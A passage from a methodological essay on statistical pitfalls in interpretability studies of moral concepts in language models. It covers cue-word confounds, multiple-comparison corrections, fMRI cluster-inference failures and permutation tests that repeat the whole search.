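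The evidence is stronger for the group than for any single model. Individual ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 with the word and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it. The confidence interval was entirely inside the range for only eight models with the word and five without it. The ratio did favour morality in one version of the prompt, which included "morally" but not the two opening sentences (1.12, 95 per cent interval 1.05 to 1.18). Replacing "morally" with "socially" still gave 1.08, so most of this effect does not depend on a moral word.

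Liga and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the ten heads with their averages. With "morally" in the prompt, the models' preference for the better version fell by a median of 23 per cent for moral pairs and 28 per cent for normative pairs. The researchers then tried 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark by other researchers, half labelled acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads cut the difference in score between the two halves by a median of 37 to 39 per cent, depending on the prompt. Removing ten random heads cut it by 1 to 3 per cent.

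The matched pairs show that the heads do the same for bad manners as for moral wrongs. The ETHICS test couldn't have shown this, because all 400 of its scenarios are moral. Without the matched pairs, the ETHICS result would look like excellent evidence for moral heads, since the scenarios were new, other people had written and labelled them, and the effect was many times larger than for random heads.

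Even the name "normative heads" is too narrow, because the heads seem to take part in evaluation of every kind, though somewhat less when it concerns a thing. Their share was about a fifth larger on normative than on descriptive pairs, which suggested that they specialise in judging conduct, but the 40 descriptive pairs were all about things. The researchers therefore added 58 descriptive pairs about people that involved no conduct to judge, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these as on normative pairs (ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.09). With the word, about half of the difference remained.

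### Features that detect the word "morally"

The SAE features depended far more on the word "morally". The earlier test with swapped endings had suggested this for one SAE, and the new pairs confirmed it for all 14 SAEs in the study, which cover seven of the models. With "morally" in the prompt, the features that had separated moral from neutral pairs in the original search were 70–99 per cent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. Without the word, their activity on moral pairs fell to 1–33 per cent of its previous level.

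Liga and colleagues also tried other cues. In the ten SAEs from layer 7 or deeper, "ethically" produced a median of 79 per cent of the activity that "morally" did, "socially" 50 per cent and "logically" 31 per cent. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced 18 per cent, barely more than the 16 per cent with no cue. The features therefore respond mainly to the last word, and most strongly when that word is a moral one. The models may still encode other moral information, because the SAEs reproduced very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

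The same confound affects features for other concepts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked features by Cohen's *d* between reasoning and non-reasoning text and kept the top 100. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. They inserted the tokens in several ways and classified each feature by the strongest effect, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high. This is the winner's curse again, but here it exaggerates the evidence that the features respond to particular tokens rather than to reasoning.

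Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. An SAE's training penalises it for using many features at once. In a simplified model, they prove that this penalty suppresses a behaviour spread over many directions, while a cue word along a single direction is easy to keep. The word "morally" would therefore be easier to keep than cruelty, which can take many forms in text.

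*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) studied directions for rule-based and consequence-based moral questions. To guard against cue words, its test set used new phrasings and included pairs in which the two ways of framing a question predict opposite answers.

### What fresh pairs leave open

Testing units on prompt pairs that weren't used to select them removes selection bias, but only a comparison with other norms can show that the remaining effect is moral. Liga and colleagues found units that still had an effect on new pairs, but the comparison with other norms did not show that the effect was specifically moral.

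The researchers used half of the new pairs to choose the ten heads whose share on moral pairs most exceeded their share on normative pairs. On the other half, these heads' moral share was still 1.1 to 1.7 times their normative share, depending on the model and prompt. Selecting heads for other contrasts gave similar ratios, so this result does not by itself show that the heads specialise in morality. Heads chosen to favour normative pairs still favoured them by a factor of 1.0 to 1.6, and heads chosen to separate two kinds of norm from the other two reached 0.9 to 1.7.

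A model uses its heads in slightly different proportions for any two sets of prompts. A search can therefore find heads that are used more for either set, and the difference will persist on new prompts of the same kinds. A ratio of 1.7 is evidence about morality only if it exceeds the ratios from the reversed search and the splits between norms.

A comparison with other norms can still fail to separate the moral standard from the topic. In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers used half of the pairs to choose 25 neurons per layer that distinguished moral from normative pairs, then tested the other half with those neurons' activity replaced by its average. Without "morally" in the prompt, the model's preference fell by 9 per cent on moral pairs and by 1 per cent on normative pairs. These neurons had passed a test on fresh pairs with matched norms.

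The researchers then wrote pairs of similar situations, or "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The first is a moral matter because it puts someone else at risk, while the second is merely imprudent. Replacing the same neurons' activity lowered the preference by 5.9 per cent for the moral twins and 5.4 per cent for the imprudent ones. The neurons seem to respond mostly to the kind of situation, regardless of who could be harmed.

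*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can affect a comparison between moral and non-moral probes. The study trained probes for six moral foundations on the small model OLMo-2 1B, each using moral sentences and closely matched neutral ones. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Probes built the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013. But when non-moral probes all used one shared set of neutral statements, their average rose to 0.53, about twice the moral figure.

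The matched comparison is much fairer, but it does not establish that the content shared by the six moral directions is moral. Harm, cheating and betrayal are all bad and often upsetting, while tense and topic have little in common, so the shared content could be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study lacked the control that would separate moral from emotional content.

### The small part specific to morality

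The models in the study by Liga and colleagues could nevertheless distinguish the standards. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20 per cent from guessing. A classifier could also identify the standard from the output of the ten located heads, with a median accuracy of 83 per cent when the prompt did not contain "morally". It did equally well with ten random heads, so this information is not specific to the located heads.

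The information has a small influence on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers built a direction that contrasts words for morality with words for the other standards. When they removed this direction from the hidden state or replaced it with another standard's direction, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the models. It fell less, or not at all, on the other pairs. The researchers built the direction from vocabulary, not from the test pairs, so the result can't be due to choosing a direction that suited those pairs. However, the analysis was exploratory, and when the prompt included "morally", the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

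All the prompts were in English, and most were short phrases. The models came from three families and had at most 14 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models completed plain text without their usual chat format, so the study doesn't show how they would judge someone's conduct in a conversation.

The results also depend partly on reading the verdict from words such as "good" and "wrong". When the researchers instead had the models choose between the two versions of a pair, labelled A and B, removing the located heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for normative pairs. Equal shares also do not show whether the heads process the two kinds of judgement in the same way, because activation patching measures how much a head changes the answer, not what it computes.

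## Correcting for many units, layers and clusters

When researchers test thousands of units, some will pass a significance test by chance even if none of them responds to moral content. Multiple-comparison corrections limit these false positives. The best-known argument for using them comes from an fMRI study of a dead salmon, in which apparent brain activity disappeared after correction.

### Sixteen voxels in a dead salmon

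Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. They used a type of threshold that was common at the time, which required p < 0.001 in groups of at least three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

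At that p-value, 8,064 tests should give about eight false positives. The researchers had also smoothed the images, which blends each voxel with its neighbours, so chance fluctuations tended to form clumps. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

In a paper with the same title, Bennett and colleagues reported that between 60 and 75 per cent of the 2008 fMRI studies they checked in five journals corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 presenters did. They also noted that these corrections do not remove the inflation from circular analysis.

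The dead salmon paper's only brain image shows the result before correction. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, say this is why many people cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, although its message was that standard corrections work. The original data are lost, so they scanned another dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard as the stimulus. They again found clusters before correction and none afterwards.

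They then displayed the results with transparent thresholding, which outlines the significant voxels and fades the others according to how weak their statistics are. The image was full of noise unrelated to the fish's anatomy, and the estimated changes in signal were small. Readers need this context because noise sometimes survives a correction, as one cluster in the new salmon would have if it had been slightly larger. The equivalent for a language model would be a plot of every neuron's effect, with the significant ones marked.

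### Four corrections for one list of neurons

Suppose a researcher tests ten neurons and sorts their p-values. Without correction, eight of the neurons are significant at the 0.05 level. The table shows each neuron's significance threshold under two common correction procedures.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
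| 3 | 0.0061 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0140 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0340 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.0480 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.4600 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8300 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005, so only the first neuron passes. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5 per cent.

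Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but can let more neurons pass. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here it stops at the fourth neuron, so three pass. Both methods are valid however the neurons depend on one another, but they are stricter than necessary when the neurons are strongly correlated.

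The maximum-statistic method accounts for the correlations between neurons. The researcher expresses each result as a distance from zero in standard errors. For the first five neurons, these distances are 3.54, 2.79, 2.74, 2.54 and 2.46. She then shuffles the moral and neutral labels many times and records the largest of the ten distances after each shuffle. A neuron passes if its real distance exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima. If the neurons' errors are independent, the cut-off is 2.80 and only the first neuron passes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the cut-off falls to about 2.38 and five pass, because ten correlated neurons are less likely than ten independent ones to produce at least one extreme result by chance.

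The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the neurons declared significant. Each neuron's limit is its rank times 0.05/10. The procedure finds the last neuron in the list whose p-value is within its limit and declares that neuron and all those above it significant. Seven neurons pass. The sixth passes even though its p-value exceeds its limit, because the seventh is within its own.

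A false discovery rate of 5 per cent is an average over many searches, and the proportion of false discoveries in any one list can differ from it. Suppose that 1,000 neurons were exact copies of one another and none responded to moral content. The procedure would yield no significant neurons in 19 searches out of 20, and all 1,000 in the other. Its guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. To cover every kind of dependence among ten tests, the researcher must divide the p-value limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, which leaves one neuron significant.

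Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false positives in the whole list of neurons that pass the test, but not in a part of the list that the researcher picks out later. If 950 neurons pass because they respond to the word "morally" and 50 more pass by chance, false positives make up 5 per cent of the list. If she discards those 950 and writes about the rest, every neuron she writes about is a false positive. Controlling the false discovery rate is therefore suitable for drawing up a list of candidates for further tests, but a claim about one named neuron needs family-wise control.

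### How cluster-level inference works

A Bonferroni correction for every voxel in a brain scan misses many real effects, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. Neighbouring voxels tend to be active together, so researchers often test groups of them instead.

*Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli*, a study that recorded electrical activity from the scalp, shows the steps of a cluster-based permutation test. The researchers compared two conditions at every electrode and time point, and kept the points with p < 0.05. This primary threshold only determines which points can belong to a cluster. They joined points that were adjacent in time or came from electrodes less than 35 mm apart, and summed the test statistics in each cluster to get its "mass". To see how large clusters get by chance, they swapped the condition labels 5,000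 times and recorded the largest cluster mass each time.

After every shuffle, the researchers must repeat the whole procedure, including the search for clusters, and record the largest chance cluster. A cluster in the unshuffled data is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima. As in the maximum-statistic method, this comparison controls the family-wise error rate.

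Some studies measure a cluster by its size, meaning the number of points in it, instead of adding up the points' statistics. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* uses cluster size across successive moments in time, and notes that it is sensitive to long, weak effects but can miss short, strong ones. If one layer of a language model responded strongly to cruelty and the neighbouring layers did not respond, a test of cluster size would probably miss the effect.

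Many imaging studies derive the chance distribution from a model of the noise instead of shuffling. Of the three main software packages, SPM and FSL use formulas from random field theory to predict how large clusters should be in smooth noise, while AFNI simulates smooth noise. The accuracy of the p-values then depends on how well the assumptions about the noise hold.

### Testing the software on resting brains

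Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested those assumptions in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of healthy people at rest, made up the timing of a task that nobody had performed, and ran 3 million group analyses as if people had performed it. Some analyses tested for activity within one group, and others tested for a difference between two randomly drawn groups. Any significant result was a false positive, and at most 5 per cent of the analyses should have contained one.

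The table combines their results with figures from their preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), and from the later exchange with AFNI's developers.

| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, corrected by formula | Usually 5% or less |
| Clusters, primary threshold p < 0.01 | Mostly 20–40%, at worst 70% |
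| Clusters, primary threshold p < 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Any cluster of about ten voxels at p < 0.001, without further correction | 50–90% |
| Clusters with shuffled labels, two groups | About 5% |
| Clusters with permutation, one group | Up to 40% |

The packages did not differ greatly. *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017) reported rates of 23–31 per cent for AFNI, 13–20 per cent for SPM and 14–18 per cent for FSL in one set of analyses with the looser threshold. One option in FSL had much lower rates, often below 5 per cent.

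The main cause was that noise in distant voxels was more correlated than the formulas assumed. The noise is also smoother in some parts of the brain than in others, whereas the formulas assume the same smoothness everywhere. Both make large chance clusters more common than the formulas predict. A strict primary threshold helps because it breaks the noise into small clusters, which depend less on long-range correlations.

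A stricter final p-value is much less effective. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) ran 18,000 single-group analyses with FSL and a primary threshold of 0.001. Requiring a cluster p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05 should have removed 80 per cent of the false positives, but it removed only 31 per cent.

The single-group permutation test failed for a different reason. It randomly flips the sign of each person's result, which assumes that noise is as likely to raise the result as to lower it. In one dataset, signals from a large vein matched the invented task in many people, so the noise did not cancel out. Comparing two groups removed this artefact because it was present in both. Cleaning the scans and using a two-sided test lowered the error rate to about 5 per cent. Permutation similarly does not protect against a quirk that all of a researcher's moral prompts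 share, such as ending with the word "morally".

### What the developers replied

AFNI's developers repeated some of the simulations and agreed that cluster inference could produce too many false positives. But Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, called the conclusions of Eklund and colleagues "unnecessarily alarmist" because their summary had highlighted the worst rate, 70 per cent, instead of a typical one. Eklund's team accepted that quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a view. AFNI's developers also showed that a 15-year-old bug in the software, which had attracted much of the press coverage, raised the error rate by only a few percentage points, and they added a permutation option.

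SPM's developers said the results supported their method. Flandin and Friston wrote in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that random field theory is an approximation that holds only at high primary thresholds, and that researchers already knew it failed at low ones. They considered a primary threshold of 0.001 sufficient in most cases. They also criticised using the same invented timing for everyone, since any regular fluctuation at rest could line up with it. Eklund and colleagues tested this objection in 2018 by giving each person different timing, and the error rates did not fall.

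The problem persisted even though it was known. In 2011, someone asked the FSL mailing list whether he could justify a very loose threshold that gave him "some interesting activations". The reply, which YNiC reposted for FSL users in York, said that he could not and that recent work recommended 0.001 as the limit. Yet FSL's default was still 0.01 in 2015. In a survey of studies from 2010 and 2011, 44 of the 68 that used FSL set the threshold at 0.01, while 206 of the 298 that used SPM set it at that program's default of 0.001.

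The original article had seemed to cast doubt on all 40,000 published fMRI studies and was later corrected. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols estimated how many papers were affected. He calculated that about 15,000 had used corrected cluster inference, about 3,500 of them with a primary threshold of 0.01 or looser, and that another 13,000 had used no correction. In the 2018 paper, the estimate for the looser threshold was about 2,500 out of 23,000.

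Those papers are not necessarily wrong. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) re-examined the real task studies that Eklund and colleagues had used and found that most of the reported clusters were trustworthy when judged by the false discovery rate. Eklund and colleagues replied that this might not hold for other studies. They advise being most sceptical of uncorrected results and of clusters that only just reached significance at the looser threshold. Large clusters with very small p-values are more likely to remain significant in a better analysis.

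### Inside a significant cluster

A significant result from a valid cluster test rejects the hypothesis that the cluster contains no effect. It does not show that any particular voxel is active, because the cluster may include one strongly active part and neighbouring voxels that passed the primary threshold by chance.

A significant cluster does not show where an effect begins or ends. A stricter primary threshold shrinks the cluster, and a looser one can merge it with the next. *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations*, a study of how people perceive faces, treats its cluster results as supplementary for this reason. If layers 14 to 19 form a significant cluster, a researcher cannot conclude from this that a model starts to represent care at layer 14.

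The number of clusters is unstable too. Taylor and colleagues analysed a gambling study of 47 people and then removed participants one at a time. Leaving out one person reduced the number of clusters by 25 per cent in one case and increased it by 18 per cent in another, although the full maps barely changed. Two language models with very similar curves over their layers could likewise have different numbers of significant layers if one curve lies slightly above the threshold and the other slightly below it.

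Threshold-free cluster enhancement avoids the choice of a primary threshold by giving each voxel a score that combines evidence from every possible threshold. The usual score is ∫ √*e*(*h*) · *h*² d*h*, where *e*(*h*) is the size of the cluster around the voxel at threshold *h* and the integral runs from zero to the voxel's own statistic. A voxel can score highly because its own response is strong or because it belongs to a large active area, so a high score is not purely evidence about that voxel. Researchers then apply the maximum-statistic method to the scores.

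For any set of voxels, such as a cluster, all-resolutions inference gives a minimum number that are truly active, with 95 per cent confidence. The minimums hold for all possible sets at once, so a researcher may choose a set after looking at the results. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) tested two versions of the method on resting scans. The formula-based version usually produced no false positives, so it was more cautious than necessary. The permutation-based version produced some but stayed within the permitted rate.

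This method also works for neurons, because the members of a set do not have to be neighbours. If the tests are positively dependent, the formula-based version shows that at least four of the seven Benjamini–Hochberg discoveries among the ten neurons above are real. It cannot identify all four, and Holm's procedure identifies only three. In a search through thousands of neurons, a statement such as "at least 40 of these 110 respond" would be more informative than a list of 110 significant results.

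### Which parts of a network are neighbours?

Cluster inference depends on knowing which units are adjacent, but the neurons in a layer have no natural order. They could be rearranged, along with their weights, without changing the model's behavior. Significant results in neurons 2,051 to 2,060 are therefore no more meaningful than ten significant results scattered through the layer. The same is true of attention heads within a layer and of SAE features.

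A researcher can instead define neighbours by similarity, linking neurons that write similar vectors into the hidden state or neurons whose activations rise and fall together on ordinary text. But she must form the groups without using the moral labels. Grouping neurons because they all respond more to moral prompts than to neutral ones would be circular. She may use activations on the test prompts if she ignores the labels, because the groups then stay the same when she shuffles the labels.

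She also has to decide how similar two neurons must be to count as neighbours, and should do so before seeing the results. The resulting groups will probably vary a good deal in density. A dense group of correlated neurons will produce large clusters by chance more often than a sparse one, as smoother regions of a brain image do. Shuffling labels keeps the overall error rate correct, but the dense groups will account for most of the false positives and make a smaller real cluster elsewhere harder to detect.

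Layers and token positions have an order, like the moments in a recording of brain activity. Layers are easier to compare across prompts because layer 14 always comes after layer 13. Token positions are comparable only if the prompts share a template. Otherwise, the seventh token might be "stole" in one story and "the" in another.

In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared language models with the brain activity of 52 people reading articles. They applied a cluster test to the surface of the cortex, where neighbouring points are physically adjacent, but not to the models' layers. They chose a layer by cross-validation, repeating the choice for each of the five held-out articles. For their few planned comparisons between models, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm procedures.

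### A run of six layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a researcher scores every prompt for harm at each layer along one fixed direction. Moral and neutral prompts differ at the 0.05 level in six adjacent layers, 14 to 19. If the layers were independent, a run of six or more significant layers would occur by chance less than once in a million searches.

Each hidden state is the previous one plus whatever the latest layer adds. Suppose that there is no real difference between the two kinds of prompt, and that every layer adds an independent random amount, with the same variance, to each prompt's score. The error at layer *m* then includes all of the error at any earlier layer *l*, and the correlation between the two errors is √(*l*/*m*). This is 0.97 between layers 16 and 17, and 0.71 between layers 16 and 32.

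On average, 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 layers will be significant by chance whether or not the layers are correlated. The correlation changes how those false positives are distributed:

| | Independent layers | Layers that accumulate noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of significant layers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Searches with at least one | 81% | About 28% |
| Average number when there is at least one | 2 | Between 5 and 6 |
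| Searches with a run of six or more | Less than 0.0001% | About 7% |

The shared hidden state makes false positives rarer but groups them into longer runs. In this simple model, a run of six layers would not be significant at the 5 per cent level. Real layers do not all add the same amount of noise, so these percentages will differ between models. The researcher can find the right cut-off for her own model by shuffling the labels of whole prompts, keeping each prompt's 32 scores together, and recording the longest run after each shuffle.

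If she does this and her run of six layers is significant, she has evidence that moral and neutral prompts differ somewhere in those layers, but not that each layer does something with moral content. Layer 14 may have added the information and the next five only passed it on. To find out, she would need to test what each layer adds to the hidden state, using the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks.

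## Permutation tests that repeat the whole search

A permutation test can correct for more than the number of tests. It can account for every choice a researcher made by looking at her results, including combinations of choices that no formula covers, as long as she makes all of those choices again after each shuffle of the labels.

Suppose she picks the ten neurons at each layer that respond most to moral prompts, keeps the layer where those ten do best, and reports Cohen's *d* for that layer. The test has five steps:

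1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and store the final *d*.
2. Shuffle the labels "moral" and "neutral" among the prompts.
3. With the shuffled labels, choose the neurons again, choose the layer again, and measure *d* again.
4. Store this *d*, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *B* shuffled results.
5. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

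The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling, one of the *B* + 1 labellings the researcher compares. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real result is equally likely to have any rank, so it falls in the top 5 per cent only 5 per cent of the time. With 999 shuffles, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if at most 49 shuffled results match or exceed it. The maximum-statistic method is a special case in which the search only takes the largest value.

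Hidden states do not depend on the labels, so the model needs to process each prompt only once, and a thousand repetitions of the search usually take little compute. Steering takes more, because each shuffle produces a new direction and the model has to be run on all the questions again with that direction added.

The test must repeat every choice that depended on the labels after each shuffle. If the researcher tried three ways of averaging over tokens and kept the best, she has to try all three each time. If she picked a layer by looking at a graph, she cannot repeat that 999 times, so she has to replace her judgement with a rule, such as picking the layer with the highest score.

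### Eight prompts and a hundred neurons

An example shows what goes wrong if a researcher shuffles the labels only after the search. Suppose she has four moral prompts, four neutral ones and 100 neurons, none of which responds to moral content. She searches for the neuron that best separates the two groups and finds one that is more active on every moral prompt than on any neutral prompt.

There are 70 ways to label four of the eight prompts as moral. For the neuron she found, only the real labelling gives perfect separation. If she keeps this neuron and shuffles the labels, she gets a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, which looks significant.

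But each of the 100 neurons has its own set of four prompts that activate it most. If the neurons behave independently, these sets cover about 53 of the 70 possible labellings, and for each of those the search would find a neuron that separates the groups perfectly. Repeating the search for every labelling therefore gives a p-value of about 53/70, or 0.76. The first test measured how often this particular neuron would do so well with other labels, but she had chosen the neuron because it did well with these.

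The same distinction applies to the classifier that Kriegeskorte and colleagues trained on random numbers, which was more than 90 per cent accurate. If they had shuffled the labels but kept their chosen voxels, accuracy would have dropped to about 50 per cent, making the real result look impressive. Choosing new voxels after each shuffle would have produced equally high accuracy with meaningless labels.

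### An axis rebuilt 20,000 times

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, ran both kinds of test on the same data. They sorted 75 social roles into five levels, from individuals, such as a worried parent, to national and global figures, such as the president of the World Bank. They had language models answer 240 questions in each role and averaged the hidden states for each role. To get an axis, they subtracted the mean of the two lowest levels from the mean of the two highest. A role's position along this axis had a rank correlation of 0.95 with its level in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

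However, 60 of the 75 roles, all but those in the middle level, had helped to define the axis. The researchers therefore ran one test that kept the axis and shuffled the levels, and three that built a new axis each time from different groups of roles. The table gives the p-values for the fixed-axis test and for the one that shuffled all 75 labels before rebuilding the axis.

| What the test measured | Axis | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
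|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the roles | Fixed | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Order of the roles | Rebuilt | 0.131 | 0.071 |
| Alignment with the main direction of variation | Rebuilt | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Gap between the two highest levels | Rebuilt | 0.32 | 0.32 |

None of the 20,000 shuffles matched the real ordering when the axis was fixed, but about 2,600 did in Qwen3-8B when the axis was rebuilt. Qin and colleagues explain that the fixed-axis test ignores how the roles at the two ends shaped the axis. They also state that some of their tests were not significant, and that the order of all five levels is not independent evidence.

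To get 0.131, the researchers must have compared the rebuilt axes with the roles' real levels. The figure is too high for a test that scored each rebuilt axis against the shuffled levels that produced it. Such an axis depends only on which roles the shuffle put in the top and bottom groups. Even if it separated those groups perfectly, the two levels within each group would be in random order, so the correlation would average about 0.88 and almost never reach 0.95.

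That comparison tests whether the right labels order the roles better than an arbitrary contrast does. Often they don't, probably because the roles differ mainly along one direction, which accounts for 53 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-8B and itself follows social scale. An arbitrary contrast will often point roughly along that direction. The high p-value therefore does not suggest that the hidden states are unrelated to social scale. Testing whether the two are related at all would require using the shuffled levels both to build each axis and to score it. The fixed-axis test doesn't do this either, so it compares the correlation of 0.95 with values near zero, although building an axis from meaningless labels could by itself produce a correlation as high as 0.88.

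### How small can the p-value get?

A permutation test with *B* shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(*B* + 1), so the minimum with 999 shuffles is 0.001. The p-value of 0.00005 for the fixed axis is 1/20,001, the lowest that 20,000 shuffles allow.

Running more shuffles cannot make a small p-value possible if the labels have only a few distinct arrangements. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether probe directions for six moral foundations form the two clusters that the theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. There are 20 ways to assign six foundations to two groups of three, but swapping the names of the groups changes nothing, so only ten splits are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.10, and the test could not be significant at the 0.05 level even if the model had exactly the predicted structure.

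The p-values in OLMo-2 1B ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across layers, and the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. This does not support the theory, but Reblitz-Richardson rightly says the test was underpowered and does not show that the clusters are absent. More sentences about each foundation would make the directions more precise but would not add any splits. Seven foundations in groups of three and four would give 35 splits and a minimum p-value of 0.03.

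Another test in the same study had plenty of possible labellings. It used 15 directions, each built from dilemmas that set one foundation against another. Directions that shared a foundation, such as care against fairness and care against loyalty, had an average cosine similarity of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for those that shared none. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a gap that large, giving a p-value of 0.0001. This is for layer 13, where the gap was largest, so the test should have repeated the choice of layer in each shuffle. The omission matters little here because multiplying the p-value by 16, the number of layers, still gives only 0.0016.

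Shi reports a p-value that is impossible for the permutation test the paper describes. The study had found one direction for whether a question appeals to a rule or to consequences, and another for whether the judgement is permissive. To test whether the two work independently, Shi added one at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then reversed the order. Reversing the order changed the model's preference for "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by an average of 0.719 across 30 questions. For 100 pairs of random vectors, the average change was 0.915, with a standard deviation of 0.134. The observed value was at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, but the paper gives p < 0.0001.

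With about eight of the 100 random pairs below the observed value, the formula gives a p-value of (1 + 8)/101, or 0.09. The smallest p-value it could give with 100 pairs is 0.01. A normal approximation gives a similar one-sided p-value of 0.07, since 0.719 is 1.46 standard deviations below the mean. The paper also reports a *t* statistic of −4.20, which may come from comparing the 30 questions with the average random pair. With enough questions, almost any pair of directions would differ detectably from that average, so such a difference doesn't show that the pair is unusual. The comparison with random pairs is weak evidence that the order matters less for these two directions than for random ones, and it does not support Shi's conclusion that the difference is significant.

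Random vectors are also an imperfect comparison. In another of Shi's tests, the first direction changed the model's answers about 2.3 times as much as random vectors of the same length did. The random pairs therefore differ from the real pair in how strongly they affect answers, as well as in being independent. Directions trained the same way on shuffled labels would be a closer match.

The number of shuffles a researcher needs depends on how many p-values she corrects. If she gives each of 10,000 neurons its own permutation test and applies the Bonferroni correction, she needs p-values below 0.000005 and therefore at least 200,000 shuffles. If she repeats the whole search for each shuffle and stores only the final result, she has a single p-value, and 999 shuffles may be enough. A p-value near 0.05 would then have a standard error of about 0.007, so she would need more shuffles if the result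 is borderline.

### Which labels may change places

Shuffling is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every shuffled dataset would have been as likely as the real one, a condition called exchangeability. Whether this condition holds depends on how the researcher made the prompts.

In a set of minimal pairs, each moral sentence has a neutral partner about the same people and setting. The analyst should randomly swap the two labels within each pair with probability one half. Twenty pairs allow more than a million labellings. Shuffling all 40 labels freely could label both sentences about a hospital "moral" and both about a school "neutral", which would add differences between topics to the null distribution. If activations within a pair correlate at 0.8, free shuffling makes the null distribution about 2.2 times too wide, and the analyst will miss real effects.

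Paraphrases cause the opposite error. Suppose she has five moral and five neutral stories, each in ten wordings, and a neuron's activations on two wordings of the same story correlate at 0.8. If she shuffles the 100 labels individually, wordings of the same story get different labels, which makes the null distribution much too narrow. A neuron that doesn't respond to moral content would then appear significant about half the time. She should give all ten wordings of a story the same label in every shuffle. That leaves 252 labellings, which is enough to reach a p-value of 0.004.

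Templates need the same treatment. If every template has both moral and neutral versions, she can shuffle the labels within each template. If all the moral prompts end in "is morally" and all the neutral ones in "is typically", as in the first search by Liga and colleagues, she can keep each template's prompts together, but then only two labellings are possible and the p-value cannot fall below 0.5.

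Free shuffling also assumes that activations are equally variable in both groups. Suppose 500 stories about care and 50 about loyalty produce the same average activation, but the standard deviation is twice as large for loyalty. A permutation test of the difference in means would be significant about 25 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Researchers can largely prevent this by using groups of equal size, or by dividing the difference by a standard error calculated with a separate variance for each group.

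### What chance means for a deterministic model

It may seem odd to calculate p-values for a model's hidden states, because they do not vary from run to run. If a neuron is more active on one set of 50 stories than on another, the difference is a fact about those 100 stories.

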